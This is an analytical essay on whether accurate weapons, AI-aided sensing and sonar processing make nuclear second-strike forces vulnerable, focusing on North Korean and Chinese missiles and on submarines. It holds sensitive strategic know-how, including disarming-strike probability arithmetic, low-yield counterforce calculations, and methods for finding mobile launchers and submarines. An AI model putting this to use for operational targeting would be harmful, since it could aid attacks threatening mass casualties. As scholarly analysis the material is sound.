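# AI-Enabled Sensing, Nuclear Second-Strike Forces and the Stability of a US Military Lead over China

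## Second-strike forces and Lieber and Press's case that they are becoming vulnerable

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. Retaliation with the surviving weapons is called a second strike, and a force's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate is called its survivability. From about the 1970s, most strategists took the survivability of the American and Soviet arsenals for granted. Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, challenged that confidence in 2017 in *The New Era of Counterforce*, an article in the journal *International Security*. They argued that accurate weapons, better sensors and faster data processing are making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Their argument is especially relevant to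 the United States, which leads in many of these technologies, and to China, which relies partly on mobile, concealed missiles.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate, it is a disarming strike. Two states are in a condition of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. MAD is a condition rather than a policy, so a government can be in it unwillingly and try to get out. American planners use the term "offset" for a technological advantage that makes up for a rival's strength in numbers or position. Nuclear weapons offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth aircraft later served the same purpose. A lead in AI-enabled sensing could offset China's advantage of fighting close to its own coast. But sensors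 good enough to find conventional missile launchers may also find nuclear ones, which would threaten China's second-strike forces.

States protect their nuclear forces through hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening means putting missiles, aircraft and command posts inside structures that resist blast, heat and shock, such as reinforced underground silos. Concealment means keeping the enemy from knowing where the weapons are. Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), which carry long-range nuclear missiles, depend on concealment, as do mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles. Redundancy means having more than the minimum, with several types of weapon, many bases and spare command links.

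A silo is hard to hide during construction and cannot move once an enemy has found it. Mobile launchers and submarines are usually easy to destroy once found. Lieber and Press point out that concealment can also fail all at once, because an enemy that works out how to find one launcher may be able to find most of them, and the owner may never learn that this has happened.

### Why a disarming strike must find almost everything

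Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, argues that a disarming strike is difficult because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide easily, missiles carry them through most defenses, and each does so much damage that an attacker who misses a few may lose several cities.

An attacker can have a high chance of destroying each launcher and still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average, 5 launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6 percent. In general, with *n* launchers and a chance *p* of destroying each, the expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*) and the chance that none survives is *p* to the power *n*.

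| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

To destroy a launcher, the attacker has to find it, track it until a weapon arrives, and then hit it. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, the attacker destroys the launcher 94 percent of the time. The size of the arsenal matters about as much as the attacker's skill, so a method that threatens North Korea's force may do little against a larger one.

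The 0.6 percent figure assumes, for simplicity, that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Real failures to destroy launchers are correlated, because one jammed satellite or one undiscovered garrison could save a whole group. If the average remains five survivors, this correlation makes it more likely than 0.6 percent that every launcher is destroyed, and also makes it more likely that ten or twenty survive.

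Analysts disagree about how many weapons must survive a first strike to deter it. Optimists, in Press's account, hold that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter most leaders. Pessimists answer that deterrence must also work on a desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation has to be close to certain. Missile defenses could raise the number of weapons required, because a defense that could not stop a full attack might stop a handful of surviving missiles.

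Lieber and Press argue that nuclear-armed states have good reason to keep competing over arms, allies and strategic territory, because an arsenal that is safe today can become vulnerable later. The theory of the nuclear revolution, which they associate with Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, says that a state with a survivable arsenal is basically secure and can stop worrying about these things. Lieber and Press's explanation for the continued competition is simpler than that of Waltz and Jervis, who attribute it to error and bad politics. Their evidence that arsenals can become vulnerable concerns accuracy and sensing.

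### Accuracy and hardened targets

Lieber and Press estimate the effect of accuracy with formulas that nuclear analysts have used for decades. They model one US warhead attacking a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure. The warhead can hit (explode close enough to destroy the silo), miss, or fail because the booster, guidance or warhead malfunctions. A warhead on the best US land-based missile had about a 54 percent chance of destroying the silo in 1985 and a 74 percent chance in 2017. Over the same period, the chance for a submarine-launched missile rose from 9 percent to 80 percent, if the missile carried the larger of its two warhead types.

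Lieber and Press's 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the last figure at about 90 percent rather than the article's 80 percent. The difference probably comes from assumptions about missile reliability. The traditional assumption is that 80 percent of missiles work, while Lieber and Press think the true rate for modern missiles is above 90 percent. The article's figure is the better one to compare with the 9 percent for 1985, because both appear to rest on the traditional assumption.

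One warhead per silo was never going to be enough. Two warheads with a 54 percent chance each give a combined chance of 79 percent, and against 200 silos that leaves 42 standing, the number that Lieber and Press report for an attack with 1985 missiles. Press puts the two-warhead chance today at about 96 percent. That would still leave 8 silos out of 200. (Two shots at 74 percent would give 93 percent, so the 96 fits the submarine missile better than the land-based one to which Press attaches it.)

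For decades, a problem called fratricide kept planners from making up for misses by sending more warheads at each silo. Warheads that arrive too close together destroy or deflect one another, so they must be spaced at least 3 to 5 seconds apart. An explosion near the ground throws up vaporized earth, which cools into a cloud of particles within 6 to 8 seconds. A warhead that flies into the cloud at full speed is likely to be lost, and the particles take about 20 minutes to settle. Only two warheads can therefore arrive before the cloud forms, so if the first one missed, its dust shielded the silo from any sent after the second.

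Accuracy loosens this constraint because the dust matters only after a miss. A first warhead that hits has already destroyed the target, and one that malfunctions normally doesn't explode near it, so no cloud forms there. As guidance improved, misses became rare and most of the remaining losses were malfunctions. Planners could then add a third warhead per target. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, two warheads leave 1 target in 100 intact and three leave 1 in 1,000. Against 200 silos, an average of 2 would survive two warheads each, and 0.2 would survive three.

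Lieber and Press describe two further improvements. The first is a new fuse on US submarine missiles, which measures how far the warhead has strayed from its expected path and adjusts the height of the explosion. A warhead that would fall short explodes lower, so that it travels farther first, and one that would overshoot explodes sooner. This makes the smaller submarine warhead useful against silos. In 2016 the United States had 768 of the smaller warheads and 384 of the larger ones, so the fuse roughly tripled the number of submarine warheads that could be used effectively against silos. The second improvement is rapid retargeting, which lets crews reassign a failed missile's target to a missile held in reserve. In the model, two large warheads per target with retargeting, or three without it, destroy all 200 silos, while two small warheads per target with the new fuse leave one silo intact.

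This assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. A state that can detect the attack may launch on warning, firing its missiles before the warheads land. Lieber and Press leave this possibility, the attacker's skill and the quality of the target intelligence out of their model. They present the results more as evidence of a trend than as a forecast for any one arsenal.

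Accuracy also permits smaller explosions. The radius within which a nuclear weapon destroys a hard target grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker do the same job with one eighth of the yield. By Press's figures, the typical miss distance of US ballistic missiles fell from 183 meters in the mid-1980s to the equivalent of about 60 meters, counting the benefit of the new fuse. That is a factor of three, which would allow about one twenty-eighth of the yield. (Press treats the change as two halvings and arrives at one sixty-fourth.)

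Low yield matters because it allows a weapon to destroy a hardened target with little fallout. An explosion near the ground sucks up debris, which mixes with radioactive material and comes down wherever the wind carries it. An explosion high enough to avoid this produces very little fallout. The height required grows slightly faster with yield than the destructive radius does, so only a very small weapon can crush a silo from a safe height. Lieber and Press calculate that the largest yield that can do this is 0.35 kilotons for a silo built to withstand 3,000 psi and 50 kilotons for a mobile-missile shelter built to withstand 1,000 psi.

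Lieber and Press used Defense Department fallout software to compare two attacks on five invented target sites around the edge of North Korea, one with ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level and the other with twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air. Either attack had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying each target. The large weapons would kill millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. Deaths from the small ones would be comparable to those in conventional operations, provided that the targets lay outside cities. Lieber and Press infer that a leader might be less reluctant to order such a strike. But at 95 percent per target, the chance of destroying all five is only 77 percent.

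### Sensing and hidden targets

Accurate weapons are no use if the attacker does not know where the target is. Lieber and Press say the biggest remaining obstacle to counterforce is getting intelligence on targets, especially mobile forces, and they describe five trends that are making this intelligence easier to get.

- **Platforms.** Drones, undersea vehicles, hidden ground sensors and cyberspying now supplement the satellites, submarines and piloted aircraft of the Cold War.
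- **Signals.** Sensors collect across the whole electromagnetic spectrum. Analysts can identify vapors leaking from a distant facility or detect underground structures.
- **Persistence.** Early spy planes and satellites took snapshots. A drone can circle for hours, and a ground sensor can watch a road junction for months, which makes it possible to follow a weapon as well as count it.
- **Resolution.** The first US reconnaissance satellite could make out objects about 25 feet across. By 2017 commercial satellites managed 1 foot, and US spy satellites reportedly less than 4 inches.
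- **Transmission speed.** Satellite film once took weeks to reach an analyst. Images now arrive in nearly real time.

AI plays a very small part in Lieber and Press's 2017 case, which is about sensors and geometry. They name AI in a list of products of the computer revolution, but none of their calculations depends on it, so whatever AI adds is additional to their case. Six years later, Press had revised the five trends, replacing transmission speed with growth in computer processing, which he introduced with the words "perhaps most importantly". His reason was that AI can pick concealed and moving targets out of large quantities of sensor data. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, likewise counts machine learning and small satellites among the technologies now in dispute.

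Lieber and Press do not model the vulnerability of submarines, and secrecy limits the evidence they can offer. They argue from the Cold War, when the US Navy trailed Soviet ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) for some periods, and from a list of newer tools that includes seabed networks of passive sonar (which detects a submarine by listening for the sound it makes), laser detection and unmanned vehicles. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the logic but notes that it does not establish how vulnerable submarines are today.

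### The North Korea model

Lieber and Press discuss mobile launchers in much more detail. They imagine a US-led operation against a small North Korean force that stays in hardened shelters in peacetime and partly disperses in a conflict. Before the war, intelligence agencies would map the bases, patrol routes and routines. During the war, some sensors would detect possible launchers over a wide area, and others would then provide enough detail to identify them.

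The model begins with satellites that carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces detailed images from a moving platform, even at night and through cloud. Newer processing allows SAR to image moving objects, which older systems could not do. A civilian satellite had already scanned strips 150 kilometers wide in enough detail to show truck-sized objects. If such a strip is centered on a missile base, a launcher must travel at least 75 kilometers to leave it, which takes two hours or more at about 40 kilometers per hour on winding roads.

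But satellites stay overhead only briefly, and mountains block their view. To measure both effects, Lieber and Press built a digital map of North Korea's roads, calculated which stretches a satellite could see from each position, and counted how often satellites came within useful range. A satellite passing as far as 1,500 kilometers to the side could see, on average, 90 percent of the roads. Each satellite made about 2.5 such passes a day.

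The gap between passes depends on how many satellites are available. Lieber and Press put it at 24 minutes in the most generous case, where the United States and its close allies pool their data. The twenty military and intelligence satellites they list would average one pass about every 29 minutes at 2.5 passes each, so the 24-minute figure must reflect slightly more favorable assumptions. By the same arithmetic, the six that belonged to the United States would together make a pass about every 96 minutes, close to the 90 minutes that Lieber and Press give for US satellites alone in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018). A launcher can drive about 16 kilometers in 24 minutes, which may be enough to get from one shelter to the next if the crew knows the satellites' orbits precisely and nothing delays it.

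Drones fill some of the gaps. In the model, four Global Hawks, large unmanned aircraft with powerful radar, fly continuous orbits 80 kilometers outside North Korean territory, beyond the reach of most of its air defenses. They fly at 60,000 feet and their radar has a range of 240 kilometers, but the beam meets the ground at such a shallow angle that mountains hide much of the country. Together they cover 54 percent of the roads. North Korea could still move its launchers in the north-central region, beyond the drones' radar coverage.

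To cover the interior, Lieber and Press add four stealthy drones that fly inside North Korean airspace. The drones stay low, behind terrain, until another sensor reports a suspicious vehicle, and then have five minutes to get into position and look at it. Each can fly about 67 kilometers in that time, and its sensors reach another 50. The four drones can inspect vehicles on 84 percent of the roads, and the two groups of drones together cover 97 percent. Keeping four orbits filled around the clock would take at least 12 aircraft, before any losses to air defenses.

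The 97 percent figure is a share of roads, not the share of launchers that would be destroyed. Some launchers may be in tunnels. An attacker would still have to tell a launcher in plain view apart from other trucks and hit it before it moved. Even if each launcher had a 97 percent chance of being destroyed, a force of 20 would have nearly an even chance of keeping at least one. In a footnote, Lieber and Press warn against applying their results directly to China or Russia, which have more territory, different terrain, bigger arsenals and more modern defenses. They believe the same trends are making those arsenals more vulnerable too, but more slowly.

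### Countermeasures

Lieber and Press expect the targets of this surveillance to jam radars, attack satellites, build decoys, move between satellite passes and use their radios less. They still expect the hunters to gain the advantage, partly because the hunter is usually the richer side. States that lead in sensing also learn how to hide. American skill at detecting sound underwater helped the US Navy make its own submarines quieter, and those quieter submarines gave it better practice at tracking.

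Many countermeasures also reduce one weakness by worsening another. A launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Keeping launchers off coastal roads makes them harder for offshore drones to find but leaves a smaller area to search. Extra guards and air defenses may reveal a hidden site to the enemy. The hider also has to defeat every sensor at once. North Korea might blind the radar satellites, but drones, optical satellites or ground sensors could still find its launchers. Some weaknesses take years to fix even when a country knows about them. The Soviet Union learned in the late 1960s that its submarines were vulnerable and needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures.

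In an interview for Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), the nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis was skeptical of this argument even for North Korea. He doubted that the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to commanders in time, and he expected North Korea to find countermeasures to whatever the Americans built.

The argument from wealth is strongest where the two sides are most unequal. It is much weaker for China, which can afford more missiles, better air defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Lieber and Press acknowledge that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable, though at high cost. Glaser, who introduced a set of articles on the subject, reads them as suggesting that American prospects of limiting the damage from another major power's nuclear retaliation are "poor and declining".

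## How much AI helps to find mobile missiles and submarines

Lieber and Press's North Korea model covers what sensors could see. An attacker also has to interpret what the sensors collect, and AI could help most with that. Machine learning, in which a program learns to recognize patterns from examples, can sort through far more images and sound recordings than human analysts can. It cannot show what is inside a tunnel or make the attacker's missiles fly faster, so it helps much more at some steps of the hunt than at others.

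### Learning habits and detecting vehicles

The first step is to study launchers' bases and routines in peacetime. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), one company, Planet, has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that together photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 meters. A machine learning program can compare thousands of images of one garrison to identify when vehicles leave and which preparations come before, and analysts have time to check the results. The US military has sponsored research on using machine learning to spot North Korean launch preparations. But wartime behavior may be different. A country may never exercise its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, which would leave the attacker without examples to train on.

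In a crisis, the attacker needs to watch large areas continuously. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30 percent of the time over land. Radar works at night and through clouds. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images, while moving-target radar detects vehicles because their motion changes the frequency of the echo, so it loses them when they stop. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The system could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time.

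The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each surveys ground at about a hundredth of the rate of the satellites in the 2007 study, so persistent coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. Most of this progress comes from better hardware. AI matters because no human staff could examine everything such a constellation would collect.

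Ludvik thinks the North Korea model can make mobile launchers seem more exposed than they are, given Lieber and Press's own warning about applying it to Russia or China. China has about 80 times North Korea's land area, so matching the density of the model's four stealthy drones over all of China would take 320 drones in the air. At three aircraft for each drone in the air, that would require 960 aircraft. China's launchers don't roam the whole country, so a real search would cover less ground, but the drones would face much stronger air defenses.

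### False alarms

Suppose that 100 launchers are moving among a million trucks. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, correctly flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the trucks. It produces 95 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 percent of the alarms are launchers. Even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when trucks so greatly outnumber launchers. Fetter and Sankaran give a worse ratio of about 100 false targets for every true one, at an error rate of only 0.01 percent. Their ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, compared with 10,000 in this example.

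The attacker can do much better by looking again or by narrowing the search. Intelligence about bases and routes can provide a cue, or a reason to look in one place rather than everywhere.

| Hypothetical search | Launchers flagged | Trucks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One look at everything | 95 | 1,000 |
| Two looks with independent errors, both must agree | 90 | 1 |
| Two looks, but half of the wrongly flagged trucks fool both | 90 | about 500 |
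| One look at 10,000 trucks near known bases, if all launchers are there | 95 | 10 |

Two looks help most when they use different kinds of sensor, because a truck that resembles a launcher on one radar pass will probably resemble one on the next. Requiring both looks to agree also means missing more launchers (5 more in this example). An attacker could instead set the classifier to flag less certain cases, which would catch more launchers but raise more false alarms. Either setting might be good enough for an attacker who wants to destroy a few conventional launchers, but a disarming strike needs both a very high detection rate and a manageable number of false alarms.

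The error rates may also be wrong. Fetter and Sankaran cite a US Air Force program trained to recognize a missile from images taken at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its output indicated 90 percent accuracy. The test dates from 2021, and newer systems may do better, but it shows why an attacker would want to train and test a classifier under wartime conditions. Images of a rival's wartime disguises are hard to collect in advance.

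### From detection to impact

Once the attacker has identified a launcher, software can link radar detections into one track and predict which road the vehicle will take. The remaining delay is mostly flight time. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometers per hour travels 20 kilometers in half an hour.

One option is to strike every place the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher can follow only one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them. At a dozen warheads per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads, most of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. If the attacker also had to strike the false alarms, the attack would be impossible.

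The attacker could also send its missile a new target during flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might block them or divert the warhead. Current warheads also cannot maneuver once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. A drone already overhead could strike within minutes, but it would first have to survive in defended airspace.

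### What the hider can do

Decoys add false targets, and disguise removes the differences that a classifier depends on. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launch vehicle looked like an ordinary semi-truck. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. AI could also help the hider by generating fake radio transmissions for hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters. Researchers have also made classifiers give wrong answers by altering images in ways that people cannot notice. Alterations designed against one classifier often work against others, so the hider may not need to know which one the attacker uses.

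Tunnels hide launchers from satellites completely, though watching the entrances can provide a cue. Jamming and anti-satellite weapons can open gaps in coverage, but a searching country with a large constellation of small satellites can lose many of them and launch replacements.

In a 2018 letter in *Physics and Society*, the physicist Rachel Carr and the nuclear scientist Thomas MacDonald objected that Lieber and Press had listed trends favoring the hunter without comparing them with trends favoring the hider. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but replied that launcher crews have a much harder job than they did a few decades ago, when a rival had few ways of watching large areas deep inside another country. They argue convincingly that hiding launchers has become harder, but this does not show that a rival could find nearly all of a large country's launchers at once.

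### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the US Navy laid lines of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed. Early Soviet nuclear submarines were noisy, and their machinery and propellers gave off steady low-frequency tones that travel far through water. When the hydrophones detected a submarine, analysts could estimate its rough position. Patrol aircraft then dropped sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, or a quiet American attack submarine moved in and followed it. In 2018 Lieber and Press wrote that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol.

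The Soviet Union needed more than a decade to respond, because quieting submarines is slow. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), builders have to isolate the machinery from the hull so that vibration does not reach the water, reduce propeller noise, and make parts to very fine tolerances, and skilled technicians have to maintain all of it. Most of this has to be part of a new submarine's design, and a navy needs years to design and build a class. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) called Soviet quieting probably the most important development in the naval balance between the superpowers.

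The Soviet Navy also kept its missile submarines in bastions, areas near home where aircraft, surface ships and attack submarines could protect them. US strategy in 1986 openly called for attack submarines to enter the bastions and threaten the missile submarines. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and 50 at the end of fiscal year 2022.

### Why detection range matters so much

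Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error*, object that the Cold War record is weak evidence about American submarines today. They argue that Lieber and Press assume better listening and data processing will succeed again, and never estimate the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear a US ballistic missile submarine. That distance depends on how much sound the submarine gives off. The figure is secret, but they cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, which still carries the US submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

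The passive sonar equation shows how that figure determines range:

Signal excess = source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

All the terms are in decibels, and each increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power. Source level is the submarine's loudness at 1 meter, and transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor. Array gain is the improvement from combining many hydrophones. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise for the operator to rely on it. Detection becomes likely when the signal excess is zero or more. Better processing helps mainly by lowering the threshold.

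In the simplest case, spherical spreading, sound travels equally in all directions and loses 20 log₁₀ *r* decibels over *r* meters. Take a hypothetical sensor with 65 decibels of background noise, 20 decibels of array gain and a detection threshold of 5 decibels. It can detect a 110-decibel submarine if the loss is no more than 110 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 60 decibels, which corresponds to a range of 1,000 meters. If AI improves the processing by 5 decibels, the permitted loss rises to 65 decibels and the range to about 1,780 meters, so the area the sensor covers grows by a factor of about 3.2.

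| Submarine's source level | Range before | Range with 5 decibels of better processing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 decibels | 100 m | 180 m |
| 100 decibels | 320 m | 560 m |
| 110 decibels | 1,000 m | 1,780 m |
| 120 decibels | 3,160 m | 5,620 m |

A threefold gain in area is useful, but a 110-decibel submarine can be detected at 10 times the range of a 90-decibel one, and over 100 times the area. Making submarines 5 decibels quieter would cancel the gain from processing. The formula behind these figures simplifies real oceans. Where the surface and seabed confine the sound, it weakens more slowly with distance, and 5 decibels can add more range. Absorption and changes in water temperature can reduce the benefit.

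US ballistic missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers and still reach targets in Russia, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A fixed sensor with a range of 1,780 meters covers about 10 square kilometers, so watching the whole area would take about 30 million sensors. Much longer detection ranges would make a search practical. The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble* quotes the Cold War analyst Roger Speed, who calculated that ships towing hydrophone arrays could search the patrol area in two days or less if each could detect a submarine at 50 nautical miles (93 kilometers).

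Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection in 2018, when Alvin Saperstein argued that submarines would survive any counterforce attack. They replied that submarines had not always been safe, and that new American ones would have to evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years. They added that Russia and China face a greater problem because the United States leads in undersea warfare. Their reply is a good reason not to assume that submarines will always be safe, but they give no detection range. Their last point also concerns Russian and Chinese submarines, while Snyder and Pelopidas's objection is about American ones.

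### Which new technologies help at sea

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines whether quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics could make ballistic missile submarines vulnerable to a disarming strike. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, that the improvement is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and that a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Physical arguments by Fetter and Sankaran and by Stefanick support a similar conclusion.

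**Quantum sensors** use the sensitivity of atoms or superconducting circuits to measure very small effects, such as the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only 10 times the range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate a range of a few hundred meters for conventional magnetic sensors and perhaps 10 kilometers at the theoretical limit, before allowing for natural changes in the magnetic field that can mask the signal. If the sensors had a reliable range of 5 kilometers, scanning the US patrol area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones flying continuously or 100,000 underwater ones. Quantum sensors that measure gravity would work over a few hundred meters at best.

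**Space-based sensors.** A shallow, fast submarine can raise surface waves 10 to 20 centimeters high. Radar satellites might detect these waves in their most detailed mode, but only if the operator already knew where to look. A submarine traveling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable surface waves.

**Advanced acoustics.** As submarines have become quieter, navies have turned to active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. Stefanick points out that a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so the submarine has time to avoid detection.

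**AI and passive sonar.** Software can learn to distinguish the faint sound of a submarine from the noise of shipping, weather and marine life. False alarms are a problem, as they are on land, because a search may involve thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target. Listening for longer or using more hydrophones helps, but Stefanick argues that changes in the ocean limit both methods, and that new signal processing is unlikely to make up for quieter submarines.

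The US Navy tried an AI sonar system, SensorMAX, near Hawaii in July 2026. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, and the system helped their crews identify the sounds, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, said that a crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, and that operators could retrain the software on a new sound in under five minutes. Both are advantages in a search, but the published figures do not show that a sonobuoy can hear a quiet submarine from farther away.

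### The case for transparent oceans

The best case for the hunter rests on watching limited areas rather than a whole ocean. The Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* proposes concentrating uncrewed sensors in an opponent's home waters and at choke points, the narrow passages that submarines must use. Attack submarines would then go where the sensors directed them instead of spending their time searching. Asia Times describes a further step, in which AI combines data from sonar receivers on many ships, drones and aircraft, and perhaps from fiber-optic cables on the seabed. Separating the receivers from the transmitter would also weaken Stefanick's point about active sonar, since a submarine that detected the pulse would not know where the receivers were.

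*Transparent Oceans* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) argues that the task of countering these detection technologies "may be insuperable". Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute predicts more cautiously that larger fleets of underwater drones will make the seabed more transparent over time (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*).

Bruce Jones and David Victor disagree, arguing in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that the laws of physics, for now, keep the seas far from transparent. *Brookings Report Questions AI's Undersea Edge* (2026), a news summary, says they expect physics to limit underwater "kill webs" (networks that link sensors and weapons) and stealth to matter more than connectivity. Jones told O'Connor that physics limits how far and fast underwater drones can travel and how much they can communicate at a distance.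 Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone has to send data slowly by sound, which others may hear, or come close to the surface.

Choke-point sensors look like the most practical tool for finding submarines, because they need only a short range and can connect to shore by cable. Following every submarine afterward is much harder. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an underwater drone would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. If the drones lost contact, the search would have to start again, and the submarine could move into water that the searcher had already checked. Under the standard formula for random search, searching an area equal to the whole region gives a 63 percent chance of finding the submarine, and searching three times that area gives a 95 percent chance.

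### Whose submarines, and where

In *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans*, Cote (2019) argues that how hard it is to hide a submarine depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American missile submarines are very quiet and have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. To find them, Russia and China would have to search far from home, without a ring of friendly coastlines to start from.

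China's position is less favorable. Its submarines are probably noisier, and US allies near their ports can help watch them leave. Stefanick says they are believed to patrol mainly in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. A search there covers far less water than a search for American submarines, so a modest improvement in sonar range matters more. Sensors in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, might detect a Chinese submarine heading for the Pacific, but they would miss one that stayed in the South China Sea.

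To hunt that submarine, American forces would have to enter waters that China can defend with aircraft, mines and its own attack submarines. China could also use AI and underwater sensors to find those forces. Stefanick expects the defender to have the advantage over the next 20 years, because a country can install and maintain sensors near its own coast more easily than a distant rival can. In a war, the United States would also need its 50 or so attack submarines for other tasks, including sinking ships, striking targets on land and protecting supplies.

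## China's concerns about its arsenal and its response

Most of China's nuclear arsenal is on land, in silos and on mobile launchers, and submarines carry only a small part. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in July 2026. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military put the total in the low 600s. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that was similar to the previous year's figure, after growth of about 100 warheads a year since 2020. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, but it has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 by 2035.

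The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and colleagues, except for the two rows marked "Pentagon".

| Part of the force | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 475, over 300 of which may have missiles | July 2026 |
| New silos for solid-fuel missiles | 320, in three desert fields | July 2026 |
| New silos with missiles in them | more than 100 (Pentagon) | December 2025 |
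| Silos for the older liquid-fuel DF-5 missile | 18, rising to 48 | July 2026 |
| Mobile launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile | about 300, with perhaps 100 nuclear warheads | July 2026 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 6, with 12 missiles each | July 2026 |
| Early-warning satellites | probably 5 (Pentagon) | early 2025 |

Subtracting the silos from the 475 launchers leaves 107 to 137 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, depending on how many unfinished DF-5 silos the total includes. The warhead count is also uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, but they have not seen widespread loading of missiles there in commercial satellite images.

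### Why a small force at low alert is more exposed

China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so its plans have to assume that it will absorb an attack before it fires. A small force is less likely to have any launchers left after an attack. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 36 percent chance of destroying all of a force of 20, but less than a 1 percent chance of destroying all of a force of 100. Better sensing would therefore threaten a small force well before a large one.

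China keeps its nuclear forces on low alert. It probably stores nearly all its warheads away from the missiles, and the Central Military Commission, the top military command, has to release them. An attacker could therefore strike storage sites, transport routes or command links without finding every launcher. Machine learning can also pick out changes between repeated satellite images, such as convoys leaving a storage site.

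According to *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a study of China's nuclear posture, Chinese leaders considered losing control of forces on alert a greater danger than a disarming strike, which gave them a reason to accept this exposure. Kristensen and colleagues write that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of tension, giving crews time to fit the warheads. They think no attacker could destroy every missile, because China can disperse its launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas. State media reported in 2018 that the tunnels were 5,000 kilometers long, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*.

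### Wu's model of retaliation

Wu Riqiang, a former missile engineer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, is less confident about China's past ability to retaliate. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to assess China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concluded that this ability "has been and remains far from assured", and that China must therefore have a very low standard for what it takes to deter an attack.

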